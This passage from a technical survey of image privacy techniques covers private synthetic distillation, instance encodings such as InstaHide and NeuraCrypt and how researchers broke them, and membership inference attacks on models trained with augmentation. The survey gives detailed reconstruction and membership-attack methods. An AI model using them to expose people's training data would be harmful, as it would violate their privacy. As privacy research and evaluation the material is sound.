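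*Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, changed this. In each round, the generator makes a batch of pictures, and the teacher and the student both classify them. The system computes how the student's answers should change to match the teacher's, scales that correction to a fixed length, adds random noise, and trains the student on the result. The generator learns only from the student, so the post-processing property of differential privacy covers its pictures as well.

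Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the generator learns from the teacher, as in 2024, and they state that such a generator has no DP guarantee. The student was about one to two points more accurate than with the protected generator, reaching 97.93% instead of 95.85% on handwritten digits and 91.24% instead of 90.08% on FashionMNIST.

Accuracy fell more for faces. On celebrity photographs, the teacher recognised hair colour 88.68% of the time, and the student 79.21% at ε = 1 and 83.02% at ε = 10. For gender, the teacher scored 93.53%, and the student 73.74% and 91.23%. The generated faces are noisy and have little detail but still train useful classifiers, much like the pictures that Soufleri and colleagues made, but here a proof limits what the pictures can reveal. When Liu and colleagues switch to protecting only labels, they concede that the theory no longer covers the pictures,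 then argue from appearance again, suggesting that the noise in them probably reflects some built-in protection.

The proof assumes noise with standard deviation σ, but the method's formula adds noise with standard deviation σβ, where β is the fixed length of the correction. The experiments set β to 0.005 or less, so the formula's noise is at least 200 times smaller than the proof assumes. With this smaller noise and the paper's settings for ten categories, the paper's theorem would give an ε above 100. The stated ε values of 1 and 10 hold only if the software adds the larger noise.

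### Unlimited samples

Releasing samples from a private generator is never worse for privacy than releasing the generator itself, because sampling is post-processing. Releasing only the samples might be better, since the weights stay hidden, but researchers expected any such benefit to vanish as the number of samples grew, because an attacker with enough samples could presumably work out the generator exactly.

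*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple case, even unlimited samples do not reveal a generator's weights. The generator multiplies a list z of d random numbers by a matrix of weights V, to which the developer has already added noise for privacy. Unlimited samples let an attacker compute VᵀV, which describes how the parts of a record vary together, but not V itself. Multiplying V by a rotation changes V but not the distribution of the samples, because z is equally likely to point in any direction.

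When one person's record shifts the weights only slightly, the privacy loss from unlimited samples is at most the loss from releasing V multiplied by

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

where R is the size of the weights before the noise, measured in units of that noise. With d = 51 and R = 1 the factor is 2/52, so unlimited samples cost about 4% of what the generator would. With R = 10 it is 200/250, or 80%. As the weights grow the benefit disappears, and Pierquin and colleagues proved that without a limit on their size, unlimited samples can reveal as much as the generator does. A developer who wants the benefit therefore has to cap the weights.

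The proof does not extend to the deep networks that generate faces. As a first check, Pierquin and colleagues used DP-SGD to train small neural generators on records that could take only eight possible values, then attacked them using 3,000 similar models. The attack improved at first as they released more samples, then plateaued, at a lower level for generators with more random inputs. The developer of a face generator can rely only on the ordinary guarantee from private training, which holds for any number of generated pictures.

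## Can training images be mixed or scrambled so that they are safe to publish?

The company could disguise the real badge photographs so that a training program can use them but a person can't tell what they show, then send those to its supplier instead of generated images. Researchers call this instance encoding. An encoder E turns the dataset S into S̃ = E(S), the owner publishes S̃, and anyone can train an ordinary model on it.

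Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, require that a model trained on S̃ be about as accurate as one trained on S, and that S̃ reveal little about S. The owner could meet the first requirement alone by publishing the photographs unchanged, or the second alone by publishing blank squares. A scheme that met both would protect S whatever the supplier did with S̃ afterwards, with no changes to training.

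### Blending photographs

Mixup began as a form of data augmentation. It blends k training images, using random weights that add up to 1, into one picture that looks like a double exposure. It also blends their labels in the same proportions, so a picture might be labeled "60% employee 217, 40% employee 340".

If the pixels at one position in three photographs have brightness 200, 10 and 90 on a 0–255 scale, blending the photographs in pairs with equal weights gives 105 for the first and second, 145 for the first and third, and 50 for the second and third. The 105 alone could come from any two values that add up to 210. With the 145 as well, the first pixel could still be anything from 35 to 210. The third blend shows that the first pixel is 105 + 145 − 50 = 200, and the other two can then be calculated from it.

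Training programs make fresh blends on every pass through the data, so an attacker who sees 50 passes has plenty of equations. The attacker must still find which blends share a photograph. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, showed that this is easy. They shift each image so that its pixels average zero, multiply two blends together pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The total is close to zero if the blends share no image and clearly positive if they do. Averaging the blends that share a photograph then makes that photograph visible.

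Blending each photograph only once, with images from a public collection, doesn't protect it. The attacker runs the same test on every public image, finds the ones in the blend and subtracts them. With N public images, this takes roughly N × k steps, compared with about N^(k−1) for trying every combination.

### Random signs

Huang and colleagues designed InstaHide to block both attacks. It scales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, blends two private images with k − 2 public ones, and then flips the sign of each pixel with probability one half:

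x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the private images, the p's are public images, the λ's are the weights, and σ is a list of random plus and minus signs, one per pixel, that the program uses only once. The result looks like coloured static. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way with k = 6 reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training.

The random signs make the products used in the attack on mixup cancel out, so Huang and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public images. With ten million public images and four in each blend, there are about 10²⁸ combinations.

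Flipping pixel signs at random makes an image look like static but destroys only the signs. A pixel value of 0.3 and one of −0.3 both come out as 0.3 half the time and −0.3 the other half, so publishing the flipped value reveals exactly as much as publishing the absolute value, 0.3. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020), Carlini points out that InstaHide's designers could have released the absolute values, which often leave the picture recognisable.

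### What no useful encoding can hide

Before turning to InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues proved two general lower bounds on the advantage of an attacker who tries to tell two possibilities apart.

For the first, suppose that two different yes-or-no rules, c₁ and c₂, each split the images evenly. One might be "wears glasses" and the other "has a beard". Suppose also that a model trained on encodings of n images is at least 51% accurate on ordinary images, whether the labels follow c₁ or its exact opposite, except with a small probability δ. Then there are two datasets that differ in a single record, with the same label on both versions of that record, whose encodings an attacker can tell apart with advantage at least

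(0.99 − 2δ) / 3n

The proof starts with two datasets that are easy to tell apart, one labelled by c₁ and one by its opposite. The attacker trains a model on the encoding and sees which rule it follows. The proof then turns the first dataset into the second by swapping one record at a time, first bringing in images on which c₁ and c₂ agree, then images on which c₂ agrees with the opposite of c₁. Each swap therefore keeps the record's label, and all the labels stay correct under one of the rules. The attacker's advantages over the 3n swaps must add up to at least 0.99 − 2δ, so at least one swap must give an advantage of at least (0.99 − 2δ)/3n.

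For the company's 2,000 photographs, the attacker's guaranteed advantage is under 0.02%, which is too small to matter much to employee 217. By comparison, differential privacy with ε = 1 allows an advantage of up to 46%. The theorem therefore rules out the secrecy that encryption provides, which requires an advantage of practically zero, but it doesn't rule out weaker privacy guarantees.

The second limit is more serious. It applies when the same encodings would serve for many different tasks and a model can read labels directly off an encoded image. Suppose there are m yes-or-no tasks, and that a random image disagrees with any fixed list of answers on at least a fraction γ of them, 99% of the time. If models trained on encodings answer with error rate η, an attacker can tell which of two images with the same label an encoding contains, with advantage at least

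0.99 − η/γ

The attacker encodes their own images, trains one model per task, and runs all the models on the published encoding. The attacker then compares the models' answers with the true answers for the suspected photograph. With a thousand unrelated tasks, γ can be 0.45. Carlini and colleagues suggest that models might classify blends of two images with about 75% accuracy, because half the pairs have conflicting labels. At that accuracy, the advantage is still at least 0.43.

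This argument does not always apply to an encoding made for one task. An encoder that replaced every photograph with its correct label would hide the photographs perfectly, but it would already have to classify them all correctly. A third theorem covers the cases in between. If encodings for a single task hide which image they contain, but a model can still read them, then someone could extract an almost perfect classifier from the scheme.

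These theorems do not rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction. An attacker who already has two employees' photographs may be able to tell which one was encoded but unable to reconstruct either face from the encoding alone. The proofs also assume either that the trained model works on ordinary images or that the attacker can run the encoder. A scheme whose owner never shares its secret key may meet neither condition.

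### Breaking the InstaHide challenge

Huang and colleagues published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, using k = 6. The program encoded each image 50 times and used it about 50 more times as another image's partner, so each image appeared in about 100 encodings. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed all 100 images in four steps.

They first took absolute values, which removed the random signs.

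They then trained a neural network to decide whether two encodings share a private image. They could make as much training data as they liked by running InstaHide on public images. The network was right for 91% of pairs, and running it on all 25 million pairs in the challenge took about ten minutes.

Next they sorted the encodings into 100 groups, one per private image. They built each group from one encoding by repeatedly adding the encoding that looked most similar to those already in the group. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised accuracy to 96%. A standard matching algorithm assigned every encoding to exactly two groups.

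Finally, the attackers solved for the pixels. InstaHide blends labels and images in the same proportions, so they could get the weights from the labels. For each pixel position, they had 5,000 equations in 100 unknown private values, and each equation also contained an unknown contribution from public images. They looked for the private values that made these contributions as small as possible overall.

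The equations are only approximate, because the absolute value of a blend can differ from the blend of the absolute values. An equal blend of −0.8 and 0.6 has absolute value 0.1, but blending 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.7. This error distorted the colours, so Carlini and colleagues trained a tiny network to correct them. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals. The team could check this because the challenge had used an insecure random number generator, and a separate attack on it recovered the exact signs and images. According to Carlini, renting the hardware for the main attack costs less than $20.

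Carlini and colleagues concluded that InstaHide would remain broken even with k above 100, although Huang and colleagues had recommended larger values of k for security. The attack treats the public images as noise and never searches for them. As Huang and colleagues tested it, InstaHide gives the two private images at least 30% of the total weight. If the other 70% is spread evenly over more unrelated public images, their differences increasingly cancel out. Four images leave half as much noise as one image with the same total weight, and a hundred leave a tenth. Without the 30% minimum, the private images would fade faster than the noise and this argument would fail, but a network would also have less to learn from.

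The attack would be even easier on the company's badge photographs. A label such as "60% employee 217, 40% employee 340" identifies whose photographs are in the blend, so the attacker would hardly need a network to form the groups.

### Several altered versions of one picture

Making new InstaHide encodings on every pass gave attackers the equations they needed, although InstaHide's designers had advised it partly to hinder attacks. In general, if each release combines the same picture with fresh, unrelated noise, averaging m releases reduces the noise by a factor of √m. With 100 releases, noise that typically shifts a pixel by 50 grey levels shifts the average by 5.

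Pixelating one face on two different grids has the same weakness. If the auditor wants to show employee 217's face in a report, a slide deck and a press release, she should alter it once and reuse that picture. Reusing one altered version is harder in training, because models learn better from varied examples. Huang and colleagues found that a single fixed mixup blend per image lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20%.

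Even a single encoding may expose a private image if the attacker has the public images. Carlini and colleagues encoded 100 images once each with k = 4, drawing on 9,900 public images. They trained a network to guess the missing signs, then repeatedly found and subtracted the public image that looked most similar. They identified all three public images in 69% of cases, and when the network guessed the signs well, the recovered private image was almost perfect. Huang and colleagues had tried a similar attack with k = 6, where their network corrected only about half of the flipped signs. They also cropped the public images at random, and a search for those images then succeeded about 5% of the time. The single-encoding attack is therefore much less certain to work on a careful release than the attack that combines many encodings.

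### Adding augmentation

In the challenge, an image appeared in the same position in every encoding that contained it. InstaHide's published code could also shift, crop or rotate each private image before blending it. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that this defeated the first attack. The pixels no longer lined up, so the equations mixed values from different parts of the picture. The network used to find shared images was also only 71% accurate under moderate augmentation.

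They then built an attack that accounts for the movement. Its comparison network takes the centre of each encoding at full resolution and the whole encoding at half resolution, which raised accuracy to 92%. A second network shrinks each encoding in a group and enlarges it again, spreading every pixel over its neighbours. This loss of detail helps the attacker because it makes slightly shifted copies overlap. The network then merges the copies and removes the remaining noise.

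The table gives results on celebrity faces. The score measures how similar the recovered image is to the original, and identical images score 1.

| Largest shift of a pixel | Encodings per image | First attack | Luo and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the width | 10 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 5% of the width | 50 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 25% of the width | 50 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Augmenting the images or releasing fewer encodings makes the recovered faces worse, but the new attack still recovers better ones than the old attack. Luo and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recognise the people. For part of this comparison, they trained the network on pictures of animals and vehicles, so an attacker who trained it on faces might do better.

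### What the designers said they had promised

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accept that the attack recovers their challenge images with high fidelity. They reply that it targets InstaHide's most vulnerable use, in which the owner releases the encodings. In federated learning, an attacker would usually see only gradients computed from the encodings. They add that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and that they never designed InstaHide to be as strong as standard encryption such as RSA.

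Carlini objects that this last point appeared only after the attack, and that the original paper never defined privacy precisely enough for anyone to refute its claims. InstaHide still won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, a month after its designers received the attack, and the prize committee knew about the attack.

The reply is partly persuasive for gradients, but the designers also argued that the images would be safe even if an attacker had every encoding. They also suggest that participants with little computing power could send their encodings straight to the server, which is the case the attack covers. The running time matters little when most of the grouping can be done from the labels.

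### Secret keys and newer schemes

Other schemes use one secret transformation for the whole dataset. In *NeuraCrypt* (2021), a hospital passes its X-rays through a neural network with secret random weights and publishes the outputs. Its designers warned that their tests could not prove privacy and released a challenge. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) solved the challenge by strengthening an attack with a 1% advantage until it succeeded every time.

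Researchers still propose and test such schemes. In *Secure-by-Disguise*, Rojas, He and colleagues (2026) cut medical images into small blocks and multiplied each block by a secret matrix, a kind of rotation. Blocks in the same position were multiplied by the same matrix in every image. Classifying breast tissue became about 10% less accurate. Outlining polyps in colonoscopy images got far worse, and the score for overlap with the true outline fell from 0.92 to 0.48.

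Rojas and colleagues then gave an attacker up to 100 pairs of original and disguised images to work out the matrices. The restored tissue images were useless to a classifier, and more pairs made them slightly worse. They treat this as a sign of strength, but the result is strange because a colour block of 2 by 2 pixels holds only 12 numbers. If the company adds no noise, 12 sufficiently different pairs are enough to determine any linear transformation of those numbers. The attack may have failed because of how it handled the images, such as by rounding or clipping, and the researchers call for further investigation.

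Other schemes shuffle blocks and pixels according to a key. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) describes the result as extremely difficult to reverse without the key, but does not prove this. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation of Gradients* (2026) notes that when the program leaves some blocks in place, an attacker could recover the visual information in them.

Secret transformations can also leak information when the attacker has no example pairs. Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DECOY*, studied lists of confidential numbers, such as a building's electricity use, that an owner encodes before sending them to a supplier. Their attacker knows only the range of the original numbers. The attacker finds the direction in which the encoded records vary most, assumes that positions along it track the overall level, and rescales them to fit the known range. Against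 existing schemes, their attacks had up to 95% less squared error than always guessing the middle of the range. As a defence, they propose transforming the data to vary equally in every direction, then applying a secret rotation. None of their range-only attacks on this scheme beat guessing the middle, though their proof assumes the data follow a bell curve, which real data only approximate.

### Limits on reconstruction that hold for any attack

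Testing schemes against known attacks has failed so often that some researchers now look for guarantees. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) randomises each image before it leaves its owner, which gives the encoding a differential privacy guarantee. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, argue from the earlier impossibility result that an encoding with a strong differential privacy guarantee cannot be very useful. They aim instead to show that nobody can closely reconstruct the original, even if they know exactly how the encoder works and which images are likely.

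For an encoder that adds no noise, they prove that the average squared error per pixel is at least

(1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹)

where d is the number of pixels, U lists the directions that the encoder discards, and S measures how tightly the prior pins down each direction. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Pixelating a row of four pixels in pairs discards two directions, the difference within each pair. If the pixels vary independently along a bell curve with variance v, the bound is (1/4) × 2v = v/2. With a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, any attacker's typical error is then at least 35. Neighbouring pixels in a real face are much more alike, so the prior fills in most of the difference and the bound is far lower.

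The bound held in all the researchers' tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but they warn against using the error itself as a measure of privacy. An attacker can get a low error on handwritten digits by drawing white squiggles on a black background, without identifying the digit.

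## Does training on augmented data hide whose data was used?

When the company publishes altered photographs, attackers can analyze them directly. It could instead keep the photographs private, train on them with data augmentation, and release only the model. Augmentation usually alters each photograph at random on every pass through the data, so the model may never be trained on the original.

Suppose the company installs a second camera that judges from a face whether someone has been drinking. It trains the camera's classifier on selfies that employees in its alcohol programme volunteered, each labelled "sober" or "drunk". A manager finds one of employee 217's selfies on social media and wants to know whether it was in the training set, which would mean that employee 217 is in the programme.

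### Judging by the loss

The simplest attack uses the loss, which for a classifier is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 50% gives 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training pictures, so an unusually low loss suggests that a picture was in the training set. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) describes the standard version, which flags every record whose loss is below the model's average loss on its training data.

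A cruder attack flags every picture that the classifier labels correctly. On an equal mix of members and non-members it is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

where test accuracy is the accuracy on new pictures. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, use this "gap attack" as the baseline that any serious attack has to beat.

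Augmentation should weaken both attacks because it narrows the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones. For the *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* benchmark, He, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the networks classified every training picture correctly and 69.3% of new ones, so the gap attack would succeed about 65% of the time. Random crops and mirror images raised accuracy on new pictures to 84.1%, so the gap attack would succeed at most 58% of the time.

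### Testing all the copies

Early tests of augmentation as a defence queried the model with the original photograph. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, argued that the attacker should test the whole set of altered copies instead.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow if we assume that training arrives at the weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), an assumption Carlini and colleagues thought harmless for designing attacks. If the developers trained on altered copies, the total is the sum of the losses on those copies, and the original's loss counts only if the original is one of them. The evidence about whether employee 217's selfie was used is therefore spread over all its copies, and an attacker who checks only the original ignores most of it.

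The attacker makes, say, ten versions of the selfie, augmenting it as the developers probably did, and averages the model's loss on them. To choose a threshold, the attacker trains a similar model, called a shadow model, on other pictures and finds the average loss that best separates the shadow model's training pictures from pictures it wasn't trained on.

Here are some invented losses for employee 217, whose selfie was in the training set, and employee 340, whose selfie was not.

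| | Unaltered selfie | Nine altered copies | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 217 | 0.09 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.11, 0.07, 0.08, 0.04, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Employee 340 | 0.07 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.60, 0.12, 0.31, 0.08, 0.90, 0.10, 0.42 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.15, an attacker who tests only the unaltered selfies flags both people as members, and employee 340 looks slightly more like a member. The average losses separate them correctly. Employee 340's selfie is easy to classify, but shifting it a few pixels can lower the classifier's probability for the right label to 41%, a loss of 0.90. Training had already fitted the classifier to the shifted versions of employee 217's selfie.

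The spread of the losses is also a clue, since employee 340's range from 0.05 to 0.90 and employee 217's only from 0.04 to 0.12. To use it, Yu and colleagues also trained a small network on the moments of the ten losses (their average, the average of their squares, and so on). Against a modern image classifier trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10, the network was right 70.1% of the time and plain averaging 68.9%, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack and 50% for guessing. Nearly all of the improvement came from averaging, which needs no extra training.

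Yu and colleagues also found that their attack sometimes did better on a model trained with augmentation than older attacks did on one trained without it. Because both the attack and the training differ, this comparison shows that earlier tests underestimated the risk, but not that augmentation increases it.

### A camera that returns only a label

The company might limit the attack by having the camera show only "sober" or "drunk", without probabilities, so that the manager can't compute a loss.

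Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack uses the model's labelling mistakes instead of its loss. It queries the model with the original picture and the 4d copies whose horizontal and vertical shifts add up to d pixels. It records which of these 4d + 1 pictures the model labels correctly and passes the results to a small classifier that the attacker has tuned on a shadow model. A picture that the model labels correctly however it is shifted was probably in the training set. On models trained without augmentation, the attack with the best shift or rotation beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points.

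Training on every shifted copy of 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures in every pass, with shifts of five pixels, raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7%. It also made the attack that uses the model's probabilities for the original picture less accurate. But the attack that queries shifted copies became more accurate, and even exceeded the probability attack's accuracy on the model trained without augmentation. The augmented models overfitted less to the originals and more to the 21 versions of each picture, which only an attacker who queried those versions could detect.

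Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose this training method to show the largest possible leak. Training programs normally pick copies at random. The attack is strongest when the attacker guesses d correctly, but developers tend to use standard values for a given image size, which makes d easier to guess. In a more realistic test, they took an existing training program that reaches 96% accuracy on all of CIFAR-10, ran it unchanged on a subset, and queried the resulting model with 1,000 random copies of each picture. The attack matched or beat the one that uses the model's probabilities.

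They also tested other ways of reducing overfitting. With most of them, even the gap attack was still at least 60% accurate. Only a strong penalty on large weights and training with differential privacy consistently helped, and both made the classifier less accurate.

### More protection, less accuracy

Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, used two attacks to compare seven augmentation methods and differential privacy on three image-recognition tasks. They concluded that augmentation applied to improve accuracy does not remove the risk of membership inference, and that protection reduces accuracy.

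The 2020 preprint by Kaya and colleagues covers eight methods and gives detailed figures. Random cropping adds a border to each picture and cuts out a window of the original size at a random position. The table shows the model's accuracy at two strengths, along with the loss-threshold attack's advantage over guessing. "Strong" is the setting that most reduced this advantage while lowering accuracy by less than a twentieth.

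| Task | Cropping | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | None | 81.9% | 35.8% |
| | Most accurate setting | 84.8% | 18.4% |
| | Strong | 78.9% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | None | 57.3% | 68.9% |
| | Most accurate setting | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| | Strong | 54.8% | 13.9% |

Light cropping improved the model's accuracy and halved the attack's advantage on CIFAR-10, which is more than the later paper's summary suggests. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many pictures per category, it left three quarters of the advantage. Strong cropping removed most of the advantage but made the model less accurate than one trained without cropping. The attacker queried only original pictures, so the table probably understates the risk.

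Kaya and colleagues also looked for traces that the attacks had missed. They gradually changed each picture's pixels until the model became confident about it, and measured how much change this took. When they added random noise to the FashionMNIST training pictures, the attack's advantage fell to 1.2%, but training pictures still needed about 12% less change than new ones. They suspect that the noise merely hides where the model is confident. With cropping, the attack had no advantage left, but the difference was still 5%. Because these differences remain, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, although Kaya and colleagues did not build an attack that uses them.

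### Why softer labels raise the risk

Kaya and Dumitras also count label smoothing as augmentation, although it changes the labels, not the pictures. Ordinary training pushes the model towards assigning 100% probability to the right category and 0% to every other. With label smoothing, the target might be 90% for the right category, with the other 10% split equally among the rest. Many developers use it because it often improves accuracy.

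On CIFAR-100, the most accurate smoothing setting raised accuracy by 5.9% and lowered the advantage of the loss-threshold attack by about a third. But it raised the advantage of a second attack, which trains a classifier on the model's probabilities, from 49.9% to about 79%.

The preprint's explanation is that the model overfits to the smooth labels. For a training picture of a fox, the model may give 50% to "fox" and close to 0.5% to each of the other 99 categories, as its target did. For a new picture of a fox, it may give 50% to "fox", but 20% to "wolf", 8% to "raccoon" and almost nothing to "bridge". The loss is the same in both cases, so the threshold attack can't separate them, but the even spread over wrong answers reveals which picture was used in training. He et al. saw the same effect, though the best attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 97.6% to 98.8% because their models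 were already so exposed.

A mixed method can therefore have opposite effects on two attacks, so a developer who runs only one may choose the setting that leaks the most.

### Why heavy augmentation resembles shorter training

Kaya and Dumitras introduced a measure called loss-rank correlation to compare how different methods affect a model. They used it to show that augmentation strong enough to stop the attacks has much the same effect as ending training early.

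Strong cropping, which cuts away much of a picture, changes the picture on every pass, so the model needs more passes to learn the same features. A model that has not finished learning also hasn't yet fitted the details of individual pictures. The preprint's tests of combined methods fit this account. On CIFAR-100, strong cropping lowered accuracy by 4.4% with the usual 30 passes, 14% with 20 passes and 46% with five. Distillation, another method, speeds up learning, and cutting its training to five passes lowered accuracy by only 8%.

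He and colleagues found that ordinary augmentation improved both accuracy and protection, so developers have a reason to use it rather than just stop training early.

### What protection remained in the benchmark

In tests on CIFAR-10, the best of the nine attacks was right 82.8% of the time against models trained without augmentation. This fell to 66.9% with random crops and mirror images, and to 59.9% with a stronger method that applies two randomly chosen distortions to each picture. Models trained with the stronger method were also the most accurate on new pictures, at 85.2%.

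He and colleagues then adapted the attack. They trained a shadow model with the same augmentation as the target and queried each model with ten altered copies of a picture. They gave a classifier the three highest probabilities from each copy, 30 numbers per picture. This raised the attack's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8% against crops and mirror images, but only from 56.0% to 56.9% against the stronger augmentation. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack reached 89.3% against crops and mirror images and 71.0% against the stronger augmentation, compared with 97.5% for the ordinary attack on models trained without augmentation.

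The small gain against the stronger augmentation may make the defence look more effective than it is. The attacker made all ten copies with simple crops and mirror images, even when the target model had trained on more elaborate distortions. Yu and colleagues' argument implies that the copies should be like those used in training.

### Why the studies disagree

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that augmentation can increase the leak, while He and colleagues found that it is among the best defences. Part of the difference comes from the attack, since testing only the original image usually makes augmentation appear to help. Some newer evaluations still test only the original. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) trained the target on random crops and rotations and the shadow model on mirror images, then queried with only the original picture.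 Its attack became less successful, as expected when all three steps use different versions of the images.

The kind of augmentation also matters. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used all 21 shifted copies on every pass, so in 100 passes a model would train on each copy 100 times and could fit it closely. The crops and mirror images used by He and colleagues allow 162 versions of a picture (81 positions, each with a mirror image). Training picks one at random on each pass, so the average version appears less than once in their 100 passes. Random distortions add many more versions, so the model has little chance to fit any particular one.

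Small training sets increase the risk under most attacks, which puts an alcohol programme with a few dozen members at the high-risk end. The studies used from 2,500 to tens of thousands of pictures. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared current attacks on models trained first on a large public collection and then on a smaller dataset, which is how the company would probably build its camera. Most attacks became less successful as the number of examples per category grew, with the notable exception of one that assumes the attacker has the model's weights and every training record except the one in question.

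The studies also measure success differently. Most of the figures above are averages over members and non-members. As in the dispute over condensation, such an average can hide the fact that the attack almost always detects a few people. Many researchers now report the share of members that an attack flags when it wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand.

### Current attacks

The attack that Bai and colleagues found strongest in most tests is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. To judge one selfie, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the selfie and half without. The model's confidence on the selfie follows roughly one bell curve in the first half and another in the second. The attacker then looks up the real model's confidence on both curves and computes

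probability if the selfie was in the training set / probability if it was not

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the picture was in the training data. Using a ratio corrects for easy pictures such as employee 340's, on which models are confident whether or not they trained on them. The attacker can also combine LiRA with the approach of Yu and colleagues by scoring mirrored and shifted copies of the picture.

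In April 2026, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban used LiRA on networks trained on 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with different kinds of augmentation (*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*). The augmentations included "cutout", which blanks out a random patch, and "learned policy", a set of distortions that an earlier project selected for this dataset.

| Augmentation | Accuracy on new pictures | Members flagged, at 0.1% false alarms |
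|---|---|---|
| None | 76.55% | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 76.49% | 9.95% |
| Mirror images | 72.59% | 4.52% |
| Learned policy | 80.75% | 2.91% |
| Random crops | 84.26% | 0.73% |
| All four | 89.15% | 0.18% |

Guessing would flag 0.1% of members, or 30 of 30,000. Without augmentation, the attacker would flag about 5,900 of the 30,000 members and 30 of 30,000 non-members. With all four methods, the attacker would flag about 54 members and still 30 non-members, so more than a third of those flagged would be non-members.

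This is the best evidence that varied augmentation protects the average record, and the most accurate model was also the hardest to attack. Stopping training early reduced the share of flagged members to 0.16%, but only when accuracy was 68.3%, more than eight points below the fully trained model. At least for this network, heavy augmentation seems to protect records in ways that shorter training does not.

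Rahmani and colleagues also let the attacker copy the target's augmentation when training the shadow models. This made the attack up to five times as successful against the learned policy alone, but less successful against all four methods combined. They suggest that combining the methods adds so much randomness that the attacker can't reproduce the pictures that the target trained on. However, an attacker can use whichever approach works better. The comparison also varied how the shadow models were trained, not which copies the attacker queried, so it leaves open whether a well-chosen set of copies would restore some of the attack's success.

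The computation needed for membership inference may not hold attackers back for long. LiRA can require hundreds of shadow models, but *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that trains a small number of models to imitate the target. It did substantially better than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation. Because it learns from the target's own behaviour, it might also depend less on guessing how the developers trained the target.

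Even when attacks do very poorly on average, a few unusual records can remain easy to detect. Unlike differential privacy, augmentation sets no limit on how well a future attack can do.

### Altered copies of patients' records

Researchers have also applied augmentation to data other than images. Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks*, trained a model to forecast the next 24 hours of intensive-care patients' measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the previous 24. Shifting or cropping a medical chart makes little sense, so they altered the embedding, the table of numbers into which the model first converts each record.

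The method creates synthetic examples by shifting a real patient's embedding in random directions. It favours examples that the model forecasts badly, because the model can learn something new from them, but also examples whose loss stays below the attacker's threshold, so that the attacker classifies them as members of the training set. A weight balances these conflicting aims. The best version shifts embeddings only along the directions in which real embeddings vary most. The model then trains on half real and half synthetic examples.

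The privacy measure is the share of training-set members that a loss-threshold attack flags, divided by the share of non-members it flags, so a ratio of 1 means the attack does no better than guessing. On MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, the ratio fell from 3.55 to 1.43, and the forecasts became very slightly more accurate. Mixup, applied to embeddings, reduced it only to 3.23. DP-SGD brought it to 0.99 but raised the forecasting error by 47%. On a second, larger collection, where the ratio started at only 1.32, the best version reduced it to 1.13.

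The ratio makes the improvement look larger than it is. Multiplying it by the reported share of false alarms shows that the attack originally flagged about 66% of members and 19% of non-members. After augmentation, it flagged about 92% of members and 64% of non-members. The synthetic examples count towards the average loss that serves as the threshold, and the attack now flags far more of both groups. On an equal mix of members and non-members, its accuracy fell from about 74% to 64%. An attacker could choose a stricter threshold, but Fracarolli and colleagues also tested other thresholds and found that their method brought the attack much closer to guessing when false alarms were rare.

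They acknowledge that attacks with shadow models are stronger than the one they used. They also treat the synthetic embeddings as fair decoys for an attacker, because no patient record corresponds to them. But each was made from a real patient's embedding, so a model that fits the area around it may still reveal that patient, just as the fitted shifts revealed employee 217.

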